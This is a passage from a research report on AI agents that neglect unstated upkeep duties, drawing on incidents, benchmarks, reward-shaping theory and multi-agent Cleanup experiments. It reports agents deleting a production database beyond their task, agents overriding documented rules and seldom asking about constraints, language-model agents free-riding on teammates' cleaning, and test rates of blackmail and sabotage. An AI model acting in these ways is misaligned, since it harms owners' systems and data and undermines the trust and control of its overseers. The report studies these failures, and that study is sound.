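Even when neglect comes to light, the report may not mention an agent. If a certificate expires because an agent didn't renew it, the owner will probably record an outage caused by an expired certificate. Someone can connect the outage with the agent only if they know that renewal was the agent's job. Tests of coding agents regularly find missing security checks in working code, but none of the incidents above came to light through a missing security check.

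Whether an incident becomes public also depends on who is willing to talk about it. The PocketOS and Replit cases became public because the customers posted about them, and the AWS case because employees spoke to a newspaper. Andon Labs publicises Luna's mistakes because its business is to study them. A company that finds an agent's neglect during a routine check has little reason to announce it.

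Lists of incidents have these biases too. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products, and its list includes only cases where damage occurred, so it is useful for finding cases but not for estimating how often agents neglect their duties. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) is an entry on Luna in a public monitor of AI incidents. Its summary mentions lies, surveillance and an attempt to hire somebody in Afghanistan, but not the missing staff schedule, perhaps only because the entry is dated four days before SFist's article.

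An incident can also be blamed on an agent that wasn't involved. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had let an AI agent into its server, where it deleted the whole edited season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The premiere was five weeks away, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the agent's role as disputed from the start. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster, TV4, then investigated and found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved. The raw footage survived, but the show needs a complete re-edit and won't air until 2027.

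People were responsible for keeping a working backup, and they didn't have one. This was a case of neglected backups rather than an agent incident, although the first headlines suggested otherwise.

### Why an incident can't show that reward was the cause

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted PocketOS's database. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession, but a language model can write a plausible explanation from the log and its instructions, whatever led to the action. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warned readers to be sceptical of details that came from the chatbot. The same applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked. Neither agent mentioned rewards, and even if one had, that would be weak evidence that rewards caused its behaviour.

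The public accounts also don't describe the rewards used to train these models. Luna and Claudius received their profit goals as written instructions, so their mistakes don't show what an agent learns when training rewards it for profit. Training on other tasks may have taught the models to finish quickly and skip checks, but other explanations fit the incidents equally well. The PocketOS agent may have had no information that the volume was live, and Luna may have lost the attendance policy among its notes.

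An incident also happens only once, to one agent. Nobody knows how many other Cursor agents met a mismatched credential and asked the user what to do. To find out what led to the deletion, a researcher could rebuild PocketOS's system as it was just before and run the agent many times, changing one thing at a time, such as clearly labeling the volume "production" or adding an instruction that requires a check before any deletion.

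Such runs could show whether the agent lacked information or failed to use it, but they wouldn't isolate the effect of reward. Isolating that effect would require training two copies of the same model, one with credit for checking and one without. The model's developer could run this comparison, but PocketOS and Railway could not.

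## How can duties that nobody wrote down be found and stated?

Feng and colleagues' agent closed many security holes once it had a list of them. To produce such a list, somebody has to find the duties and state them in a form that a person or program can check.

### What a well-kept system reveals

Suppose a web shop has been online for 300 days using 90-day certificates, and its certificate is valid today. A person or a script must have renewed it at least three times. A new agent can infer that the owner wants a valid certificate, even if nobody says so.

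Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). They argue that if people have been acting in an environment, its present state reflects what they want, including things they forget to ask for.

The algorithm assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the environment before the robot arrived. It looks for the reward that best explains the state $s_0$ in which she left it. Each candidate reward $\theta$ is a set of weights on features of the world, such as the number of broken vases. For each candidate, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to $s_0$, and it chooses the candidate with the highest total:

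$$\theta_{\text{Alice}} = \arg\max_\theta \; \ln \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(\text{past}, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

The algorithm allows for Alice making mistakes. It assumes that she acts almost at random when a choice barely affects her reward, and nearly always chooses well when it affects her reward a lot.

One test task is a small upkeep duty. A toy train runs around a track and stops after 10 time steps unless somebody gives it a new battery. Alice started with two batteries. When the robot arrives, one is left and the train is running. The robot is rewarded only for standing at a purple door, so a robot that maximises its reward goes to the door and lets the train stop.

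The algorithm reaches a different result. If Alice didn't care about the train, she had little reason to carry a battery to it. A missing battery and a running train are therefore much more likely if she wanted the train to run. The robot adds the inferred reward to its own:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{Alice}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward for reaching the door, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the researchers tuned. The robot now picks up the last battery, waits at the door and leaves only to deliver the battery to the train.

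Shah and colleagues also tested two methods designed to prevent side effects. One penalises any change in the features, and the other penalises actions that put some states of the world out of reach. Under both methods, using up a battery counts as damage, so the agent lets the train stop. Upkeep usually consumes something, so a general instruction to leave things as they are can interfere with it.

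The algorithm needs a model of how the world works, including facts such as how long a battery lasts, and a list of features written by a person. The world has to be small enough for the algorithm to go through every state. The robot also has to assume how long Alice had been acting. If it assumes 100 steps in the battery task, the only past that fits is one in which Alice waited until step 98 to change the battery. Hardly any reward explains that delay, and the robot performs worse.

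*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features and the listing of states with learned models. The algorithm reproduced specific skills of simulated robots from a single state, but that state came from a policy that already performed the skill optimally.

Few owners would run either algorithm on a web shop, but the underlying inference is useful to any agent that looks around for clues, with the same limit: it works only if neglect would have left a visible trace. Say an agent starts 50% sure that the owner wants the certificate kept valid. If the chance of finding a valid certificate after 300 days is 95% when the owner cares and 5% when they don't, finding one makes the agent 95% sure. But a backup that somebody tests every month may look exactly like one that nobody has ever tested. If it does, an agent that was 50% sure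 the owner wants tests is still 50% sure after finding the file.

An agent that takes over a neglected system could also draw the wrong conclusion, since an expired certificate suggests that nobody cares about it. The system's present state contains no evidence about new duties either, such as those that will follow from the 47-day limit on certificates. Even good evidence that somebody wants the certificate renewed doesn't show whose job that is, so the agent still has to check whether a script is already doing it.

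### Asking the owner

The owner may know the answer, but agents seldom ask the right question. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 command-line and office tasks. One version was complete, and the other six left out or blurred the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints. They ran five models in each of four agent programs three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent completed the task and kept all the constraints in the complete version, whether or not it had seen them.

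| What the agent was not told | Completed the task | Kept the constraints | Did both | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

When the constraints were missing, agents still completed as many tasks, but they broke a constraint in nearly every one and asked a question in only 4.9% of runs. They probably asked so rarely because an agent can keep working when a constraint is missing, though it can't get far without a goal.

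The constraints in AM-Bench are mostly prohibitions, such as not opening a file of secret credentials. The researchers added tools that tempted agents to break them, so the 4.7% doesn't estimate ordinary behaviour. The finding that agents rarely asked about constraints is more relevant to upkeep. An unstated duty, like an unstated constraint, doesn't interrupt the work, so agents probably ask about duties just as rarely, though AM-Bench didn't test this.

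Huang and colleagues estimated the value of answering an agent's questions by substituting the same agent's results on the complete version of the task, since nobody answered the questions during the tests. With that substitution, success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints are missing. The few agents that asked about missing constraints would have succeeded about 65% of the time, so answers would have helped more if more agents had asked.

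Whether an agent asks questions depends partly on the program around the model. When constraints were missing, DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 25.7% of its runs in a program called NullClaw, but in none of its runs in another called OpenClaw. An owner may therefore be able to get an agent to ask more often by changing the program, without retraining the model.

Asking also works only if the owner knows the answer, a limit that no agent program can remove. Someone who has never heard of certificates can't list renewal as a duty, and will probably say no if an agent asks, "Is there anything else to look after?" "Who renews the certificate for this site?" is a better question because the owner learns from it that the duty exists.

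### Reading the records

In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied requirements that users leave out, sometimes because they don't know about them. They first looked at 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. The rest had to come from the user, so reading the project and asking the user are complementary.

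They then built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. In one task, a web shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the reply was lost. Retrying one of these payments would charge the customer twice, so the agent also has to make sure each order is charged exactly once.

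Every task has five requirements that the agent can discover from code, records or experiments. The user's instruction covers at most two of them, and in 39% of tasks it covers none. Each task also has a version with a complete instruction. The eight strongest models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of tasks with complete instructions, but in only 3% to 28% with partial ones.

Meeting all five is a strict standard. With partial instructions, these models met between 42% and 69% of the individual requirements on their first attempt. That was 16 to 34 percentage points more than when their prompt told them to treat the instruction as complete. Telling an agent to treat its instruction as evidence of what the user needs is easy and useful, though many requirements still go unmet. Making the agent write a plan first didn't help. None of the three models tested this way completed more tasks,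 and two met fewer requirements.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent ran a test that printed the violation, but the agent never corrected it. So agents often didn't use evidence that was available to them.

The strongest models also lost more on research tasks than on software tasks when their instructions were incomplete. Liu and colleagues suggest that a missing software requirement tends to show up when the agent runs something, whereas a missing research requirement causes no error and appears only in the records. Many upkeep duties also cause no immediate error when neglected; for example, a certificate with 40 days left passes every test today.

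The tasks are partly artificial. Claude Opus 5 drafted them, and people then reviewed them to ensure that every requirement could be discovered, which is not guaranteed in real projects.

Owners of live systems often also have runbooks and incident reports. A runbook is a set of written instructions for routine work and known faults, so it lists duties that somebody has already identified. It can go out of date, just as a renewal script with a fixed 60-day interval can. Incident reports connect a missed duty to its consequences, but they contain little about neglect that hasn't caused trouble yet. An agent should read both, then check them against the current documentation of the services it depends on. For example, Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS could not have learned this from its own incident history before April 2026.

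### Learning from rejected work

TiGanEval also tests whether agents learn from complaints. If a submission fails, a simulated user reports one visible consequence, such as a customer being charged twice, and the agent can try again, for up to four attempts in total.

The eight strongest models corrected 37% to 59% of the reported problems in their next submission. They fixed at most 18% of the unmet requirements that nobody had complained about. After four attempts, they met every requirement in 23% to 63% of tasks, and each was still 16 to 47 percentage points below its first-attempt result with complete instructions. The most common mistake was fixing the case in the complaint but not the underlying rule. For example, an agent might refund the customer who was charged twice but leave the retry module unchanged.

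A complaint about upkeep should therefore state the rule that must be kept. If a user reports only that "the site showed a warning on Tuesday", the agent may renew the certificate just once. The rule "the certificate must never expire" also covers later renewals. The agent can often meet a requirement that it has missed after a complaint. Of the reported requirements that remained unmet for two more submissions, the same model met 84% when the original instruction stated them.

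Rejected work is a poor way to discover duties whose neglect does serious damage, because the owner learns of each duty only after a failure. That is acceptable for a missing test but not for a destroyed database. Deliberately causing failures in a copy of the system can reveal the same duties with less damage, if somebody thinks of the right failure to simulate.

### One duty in four forms

Suppose the owner has found that nobody is looking after the certificate and writes:

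> Keep the shop's certificate valid.

This short sentence conveys the purpose well enough for an agent to handle some unexpected cases. But it doesn't specify which web addresses count, when to act or how anyone will know the work is done, so an agent could check the certificate once, find it valid and stop.

A checkable condition fills in these gaps. For a certificate that is valid from day 0 to the end of day 47, it could read:

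| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two thirds of the certificate's life has passed (day 31) |
| Deadline | A new certificate is in use within 5 days (day 36) |
| Evidence | A connection from outside the shop's network shows the new expiry date at every web address the shop uses |
| If it fails | The agent alerts a named person, who has 11 days left |

The evidence comes from an outside connection because a new certificate file on the server doesn't prove that the server is using it. Many servers keep using the old certificate until somebody reloads their settings, so visitors would still see it expire.

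Temporal logic expresses the same duty as a formula. It extends ordinary logic with operators for time. $\Box\,p$ means that $p$ is always true from now on, $\Diamond\,p$ means that $p$ is eventually true, and $\Diamond_{\le k}\,p$ means that $p$ is true within $k$ steps. Let one step be a day, and let $v$ stand for "the certificate is valid", $d$ for "renewal is due" and $r$ for "a new certificate comes into use". The duty is then

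$$\Box\,v \;\wedge\; \Box\,(d \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 5}\, r)$$

In words, the certificate is always valid, and whenever renewal is due, a new certificate comes into use within five days. The operators make a difference, as four possible renewal dates show:

| Day of renewal | Always valid: $\Box\,v$ | Eventually renewed: $\Diamond\,r$ | Renewed within 5 days of falling due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
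| 40 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50 | No | Yes | No |
| Never | No | No | No |

A duty to renew something "eventually" is too weak for upkeep. A renewal on day 50 or in ten years would satisfy it, and no finite log can show that the agent has broken it, because the renewal might still come. Adding a deadline solves this problem. One bad day is enough to show that an "always" duty has been broken, though no finite log can prove that it will hold forever.

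The formula also makes it easier to notice a case that the sentence doesn't address. If the agent's run ends on day 34 without a renewal, the duty is neither fulfilled nor broken, because two days remain. The owner has to decide what is acceptable in that case. One sensible rule is that the agent may stop only if it has renewed the certificate or handed the job to somebody who will.

For training, the duty has to become a number. The simplest choice is a signal that is 1 on every day of failure:

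$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the certificate is invalid on day } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A renewal on day 50 gives a total of 2, for days 48 and 49. A training process can subtract points for each failure or limit how often failures occur. An engineer can also set a service level objective for the share of days without a failure.

This signal doesn't track the five-day deadline, so the owner may want a second one that becomes 1 when the deadline passes. If the second signal is 1 only once, an agent that has missed day 36 loses nothing more by waiting until day 47, whereas if it is 1 on every late day, the agent always gains by renewing sooner. The agent also needs to know how long renewal has been due, since it can't learn to meet the deadline without that information.

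Liu and colleagues use a similar notation. Each requirement $r_i$ is 1 if the finished project meets it and 0 if not, and the overall outcome is the product of all five. That works for a finished project, but upkeep needs a check of the whole history, because a single inspection on day 50 would show a valid certificate and would not reveal the two days without one. The product is also zero whether the agent has missed one duty or all of them, so a separate signal for each duty is more informative.

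Each step from sentence to signal makes the duty easier to check but also narrower. For example, if the issuer cancels the certificate early, browsers may reject it before its expiry date. A signal that only compares dates will stay at 0, but an agent that has also read the original sentence could recognise the problem. Giving the agent both the sentence and the signal is therefore worthwhile.

### Duties to achieve and duties to maintain

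Temporal logic describes only what happens. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, adds an operator $O$, where $O(p)$ means that $p$ ought to be the case. A prohibition is an obligation that something not be the case, written $O(\neg p)$. If the certificate expires, $\Box\,v$ is false, but $O(\Box\,v)$ can still be true, in which case the expiry is a failure.

An obligation to achieve requires something to become true at least once by a deadline, $O(\Diamond_{\le k}\,p)$, such as renewing this certificate by day 36. An obligation to maintain requires something to be true throughout a period, $O(\Box\,p)$, such as having a valid certificate at all times. These match the transient and invariant goals Sifakis describes, but a goal is something an agent pursues, whereas an obligation applies even to an agent that doesn't pursue it.

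An agent can break an obligation to achieve something only by missing the deadline, so a supervisor can stop checking once the agent has done the work. An agent can break an obligation to maintain something at any moment, so the supervisor has to keep checking for the whole period.

Obligations also differ in whether they still apply after a failure. An agent that misses the renewal deadline still has to renew. But if it was supposed to take a backup before an update and has already run the update, a backup is too late. A failure signal should continue for as long as late work still helps and then stop, because an agent can't respond usefully to a penalty for something it can no longer change.

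Some duties begin only when another has failed. If the certificate does expire, the agent should tell the owner and renew it at once. Owners easily leave such duties out, because a list of things that must always be true doesn't cover what to do when one of them is false. The Replit agent's duty to give Lemkin accurate information about recovering his data was one of these.

### Standards for every task

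Nobody can write a condition for everything, so AI developers also publish general principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should pay attention to a user's "background desiderata", which are standards the user hasn't stated and might not mention even if asked about their goals. For example, a user probably doesn't want Claude to switch to a different programming language.

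The constitution also limits this kind of inference. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", avoid assuming too much about what users really want, and ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. This suggests that a coding agent that finds a certificate expiring in three days should tell the owner, which is often sufficient.

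Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules because rules can't anticipate every situation. They prefer rules when errors would be so severe that predictability matters more, or when judgement may be unreliable. By that standard, an owner should write explicit rules for backups and critical patches, and can leave documentation style to the agent's judgement.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of how its models should behave, puts more emphasis on the risks of acting. It says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask clarifying questions where appropriate and control side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their real-world effects. Controlling side effects is useful when an agent might delete a volume,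 but it helps less when a certificate is about to expire, because the harm then comes from doing nothing.

### Does training on principles carry over?

Writing a principle down doesn't ensure that a model will follow it in a new situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models to behave well, and tested the models on fictional dilemmas in which an agent could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

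Training on about 10,000 examples of the model behaving well in similar dilemmas cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with almost three times as much data.

A very different set of examples, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma and never had to act itself, worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much data. Training on this advice also improved behaviour on a broader set of tests, and did so more than training on the larger set. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

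In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Improvements from the documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning, although that training targeted harmlessness rather than an unrelated objective.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models trained on identical examples of good behaviour could still adopt different values if they had first been trained on documents that discussed different specifications.

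These results suggest that a developer should explain why upkeep matters as well as show agents doing it. An agent that has only seen certificate renewals might not renew an expiring domain name unless it has also learned why owners care about continuity. But the evidence is indirect, because Kutasov and colleagues tested whether models refrained from harmful acts. An agent that did nothing could pass that test while neglecting its upkeep duties. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its reward in training that encourages it. Similarly, later training that rewards only closed tickets could teach a model to skip upkeep even if it had been taught why upkeep matters.

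In a direct test, researchers could train one copy of a model on examples of certificate renewal and another on explanations of why systems need care, then give both a different duty, such as clearing a disk that is slowly filling up.

### Long lists and unrequested work

An owner who has found 200 duties shouldn't put them all in the agent's instructions. An agent that met each of 30 relevant duties 98% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 30 only 55% of the time. The rate for each duty may also fall as the list grows. Models that review logs miss more unfulfilled obligations when there are several, and Zhao and colleagues' agent wrote fewer working solutions when it first had to choose likely security weaknesses from a list. Each check also takes steps that the agent could have used for its main task, and some duties aren't worth those steps.

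An ordinary program can get around this by storing all 200 conditions, testing their triggers every day and sending the agent only the two or three that are due. The agent then gets a short instruction when it needs one, which also makes it less likely to forget the duty. This doesn't work for duties that the agent's own actions create, such as deleting a temporary key, unless the program can detect those actions.

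Agents can also infer too many duties. Shah and colleagues warn that a robot that infers tasks from its surroundings may do one of those tasks instead of the one its owner set. Similarly, the PocketOS agent set out to fix a credential problem that was not part of its task.

Whether an agent should act on an inferred duty depends on how sure it is and how much harm it would do if wrong. Suppose it is 90% sure that the owner wants something done, and asking would do 1 point of harm by interrupting the owner and taking their time. If an unwanted certificate renewal would do 2 points of harm, the expected harm of renewing without asking is 0.2 points, so the agent should renew. If wrongly deleting an apparently unused volume would do 1,000 points of harm, the expected harm is 100 points, so the agent should ask. It should delete the volume without asking only if it is more than 99.9% sure that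 the owner wants it deleted.

This calculation assumes that the owner answers in time and that the agent's confidence is accurate. The second assumption is doubtful, because agents in TiGanEval often replaced a documented rule with their own. A safer policy is to let agents perform inferred duties without asking only when the result is easy to undo, and to have them report the rest. Once the owner answers, somebody should add the duty to the stored conditions so that the next agent doesn't have to ask again.

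## Can a bonus or penalty in the reward make an agent do its upkeep?

Once an owner has turned a duty into a signal, the simplest way to train an agent on it is to add the signal to the reward:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + F(s, a, s')$$

Here $R$ is the original reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. $F$ is the amount added to it, a bonus if positive and a penalty if negative. Adding $F$ to steer what the agent learns is called reward shaping.

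Whether shaping can make an agent do its upkeep depends on the form of $F$. Potential-based shaping can speed up learning but provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Other bonuses and penalties can change the best policy, so they can get an agent to do work it would otherwise skip, but they can also teach it unwanted behavior. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the literature sometimes uses "reward shaping" for arbitrary changes like these, which may lead to reward hacking.

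### A bonus the agent has to pay back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are harmless. The designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which says roughly how promising that state is. At each step the agent receives the change in potential, with the new potential discounted by $\gamma$:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

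Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted additions sum to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these cancel. In a run that never ends, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016) notes in a lecture that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

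Suppose an agent that installs a patch completes one fewer ticket, which loses it 1 point, and gets no reward for the patch itself. The designer gives the patched system a potential of 5 and the unpatched system a potential of 0, with $\gamma = 0.95$ per day. On the day it installs the patch, the agent gains a bonus of $0.95 \times 5 - 0 = 4.75$ points. On every later day, the system stays patched and the agent receives $0.95 \times 5 - 5 = -0.25$ points. With discounting, these losses add up to exactly 4.75 points and cancel the bonus. The agent still loses the 1 point from the missed ticket, so its best policy is to leave the system unpatched.

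Potential-based shaping is useful when a duty already increases the agent's total reward but the agent is slow to learn this. For example, if an outage would end the agent's run, the agent benefits from upkeep, but only days later. Assigning a higher potential to a well-kept system gives the agent a signal on the same day. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the reward the agent can expect from there if it acts as well as possible, so a designer can start from a rough estimate of that reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it that starts with the potentials as its value estimates. The potentials therefore act as initial estimates that further experience can correct.

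Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other addition of the form $F(s, a, s')$ is guaranteed to preserve the best policy, apart from rescaling the reward. A designer who wants to add a new duty has to give up that guarantee.

The guarantee also fails if the run ends while the potential is above zero. If the patched system in the example runs for ten days and then stops, the agent keeps $0.95^{10} \times 5 \approx 3$ points, which is more than the ticket was worth. The agent now gains by installing the patch, and gains most by waiting until the last day, because the leftover points depend only on the final state. Designers who want to preserve the best policy therefore set the potential to zero at the end of the run. An owner could deliberately leave it above zero to reward the agent for handing over a patched system, but the system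 might then be exposed until the final day.

### How large does the penalty have to be?

Suppose the support agent from the worked example now loses $w$ points of reward for each outage. This $w$ is the penalty weight. With $u$ of its 10 units of effort on upkeep, the agent's average reward is its tickets minus $w$ times the chance of an outage:

$$(10 - u) - w \times 0.4 \times 2^{-u}$$

The first unit of upkeep cuts the chance of an outage by 20 percentage points, which saves $0.2w$ points on average. This exceeds the 1 point for a ticket when the penalty $w$ is above 5. The second unit saves only $0.1w$, so the penalty must be above 10, and the threshold doubles with each further unit.

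| Penalty weight $w$ | Units on upkeep | Chance of an outage | Owner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 0 | 40% | 0.4 |
| 5 to 10 | 1 | 20% | 4.2 |
| 10 to 20 | 2 | 10% | 5.6 |
| 20 to 40 | 3 | 5% | 5.8 |
| 40 to 80 | 4 | 2.5% | 5.4 |

The owner needs only a rough estimate of the harm an outage does. Here the harm is 24 points, but any penalty between 20 and 40 produces the best plan. A designer who tried penalties of 1, 2 and 4 would see no upkeep and might wrongly conclude that penalties don't work on this agent. Very large penalties draw effort away from closing tickets, and above 2,560 points the agent spends all 10 units on upkeep and closes none.

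The effect of a penalty depends on its size relative to the other rewards. If the owner doubles the reward for tickets, all the thresholds double too, and $w = 24$ produces 2 units of upkeep instead of 3. An owner who raises the reward for the headline objective therefore has to raise every penalty along with it.

The table assumes that the agent has already found its best plan, but finding it may take a long time because outages are random. With $w = 24$, going from no upkeep to one unit raises the average reward from 0.4 to 4.2 points a day. The agent would need to try each plan for about 64 days for that difference to reach two standard errors. Going from two units to three raises the average only from 5.6 to 5.8, while a single outage takes away 24 points. To detect this smaller difference by the same standard, the agent would need about 7,900 days of each plan, which is feasible in a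 simulator but not in a live shop.

The designer can remove much of this noise by penalizing the risk itself, for instance by a fixed amount for every day a known flaw stays open, but somebody then has to estimate how dangerous each flaw is. The designer can also keep the penalty for outages and add potential-based shaping. Once the penalty has made upkeep worthwhile, the shaping can give the agent an earlier signal without changing the best plan.

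### Five agents and a dirty river

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tested altered rewards in Cleanup, a game built around an upkeep duty. Five agents collect apples from a field for 1 point each. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the aquifer that waters the field, and the game starts with too much waste for any to grow. More waste keeps arriving, and agents can clean some of it up, but they earn nothing for cleaning.

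A single agent would have a reason to clean, since it could eat the apples that grew as a result. With five agents, the apples go to whoever picks them, so each agent does best by staying in the field while others clean. Cleanup therefore tests a duty that increases the group's reward but not the reward of the agent doing it, which is a narrower problem than a duty that earns no reward for any agent.

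Agents that earned reward only for their own apples failed to reach a good outcome. Hughes and colleagues then trained agents that lost reward for being ahead of the others:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\beta}{4} \sum_{j \neq i} \max(e_i - e_j,\, 0)$$

Here $r_i$ is what agent $i$ has just earned, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ are running totals of the two agents' earnings, with older apples counting for less. With $\beta = 0.05$, an agent that is 10 points ahead of each of the other four loses half a point per step. Cleaning is the quickest way to reduce that loss, because it makes apples grow for the others. In groups trained this way, two of the five agents regularly removed large amounts of waste.

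In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the group's final score was 89 points with the plain reward and 275 with the altered reward from Hughes and colleagues. A different bonus, which rewards an agent for influencing what other agents do, produced scores of 166, 190 and 392 in three implementations. Neither method rewards cleaning directly, so an indirect signal can be enough to establish a duty, although its effect can depend heavily on the implementation.

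When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for being ahead, its benefit disappeared. A penalty for neglected upkeep that arrives weeks later may fail for the same reason, even if it would be large enough without the delay. The penalty for being ahead also had to apply to most of the group, because agents subject to it were easy for the others to exploit.

The owner of all five agents could reward each one for the group's total. In *D3C* (2020), this always led to three agents collecting apples and two cleaning. *Social Influence* also found high total scores but very unequal individual scores. In every solution that totaled more than 20 points, at least one agent scored zero or less. That would be unfair to people, but an owner has little reason to mind which of five programs does the cleaning. Hughes and colleagues raise the more serious objection that an agent can learn little about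 its own contribution from a shared reward, and this gets worse as the group grows.

Sharing the upkeep can also be more productive than a fixed division of labour. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026) trained pairs of agents on a reward that combined altruism with fairness. Most pairs learned to clean together. They took longer to learn than pairs in which one agent cleaned and the other only collected, but they earned more.

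### Language models that leave the cleaning to others

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight language models on a harder version of Cleanup, in which agents first have to discover which combinations of tools remove which waste. Five copies of the same model play five rounds of up to 400 steps on the same map, and each copy carries its own notes from one round to the next. The instructions state that only the apples an agent eats itself count towards its score. Nobody trains the models on the game, so any change between rounds comes from their notes and the game's record of their experience.

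Almost every model did better in the second round than in the first because it had learned how the tools worked. After that, cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents in nearly every team. This division of labour was apparently efficient for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, whose teams kept cleaning and kept earning. But teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned noticeably less in later rounds and earned less.

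A likely reason appears in the agents' notes. In one round, a GPT-6-Luna agent ate 39 apples without going into the river, while a teammate removed 49 patches of waste and ate none. The first agent recorded that staying in the orchard had worked well. A GPT-6-Sol agent wrote of its teammates: "Let them handle most cleaning while I harvest." Each agent sees how many apples it gets, but not how many of them it gets because others cleaned, so it learns from experience that cleaning is a waste of time. Within a few rounds, an agent can therefore learn from its own score to neglect a duty, without any reinforcement learning.

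When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but Claude scored far lower than it did among copies of itself. An owner who compared the agents only by apples collected would replace Claude, even though its cleaning keeps the orchard alive.

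Guo and colleagues also assigned roles through written instructions. Teams of GPT-6-Luna agents told to care about the whole group earned more per agent than teams told to care only about their own score. For language models, a sentence in the instructions can thus have some of the same effect as changing the reward. The study used only three maps per model, so the ranking of the models is less reliable than the decline in shared cleaning, which appeared in seven of the eight models.

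### How bonuses and penalties backfire

A bonus for an action can make the agent repeat the action instead of finishing the job. In an experiment from 1998 that Klassen quotes, researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem in robot football, where rewards for reaching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

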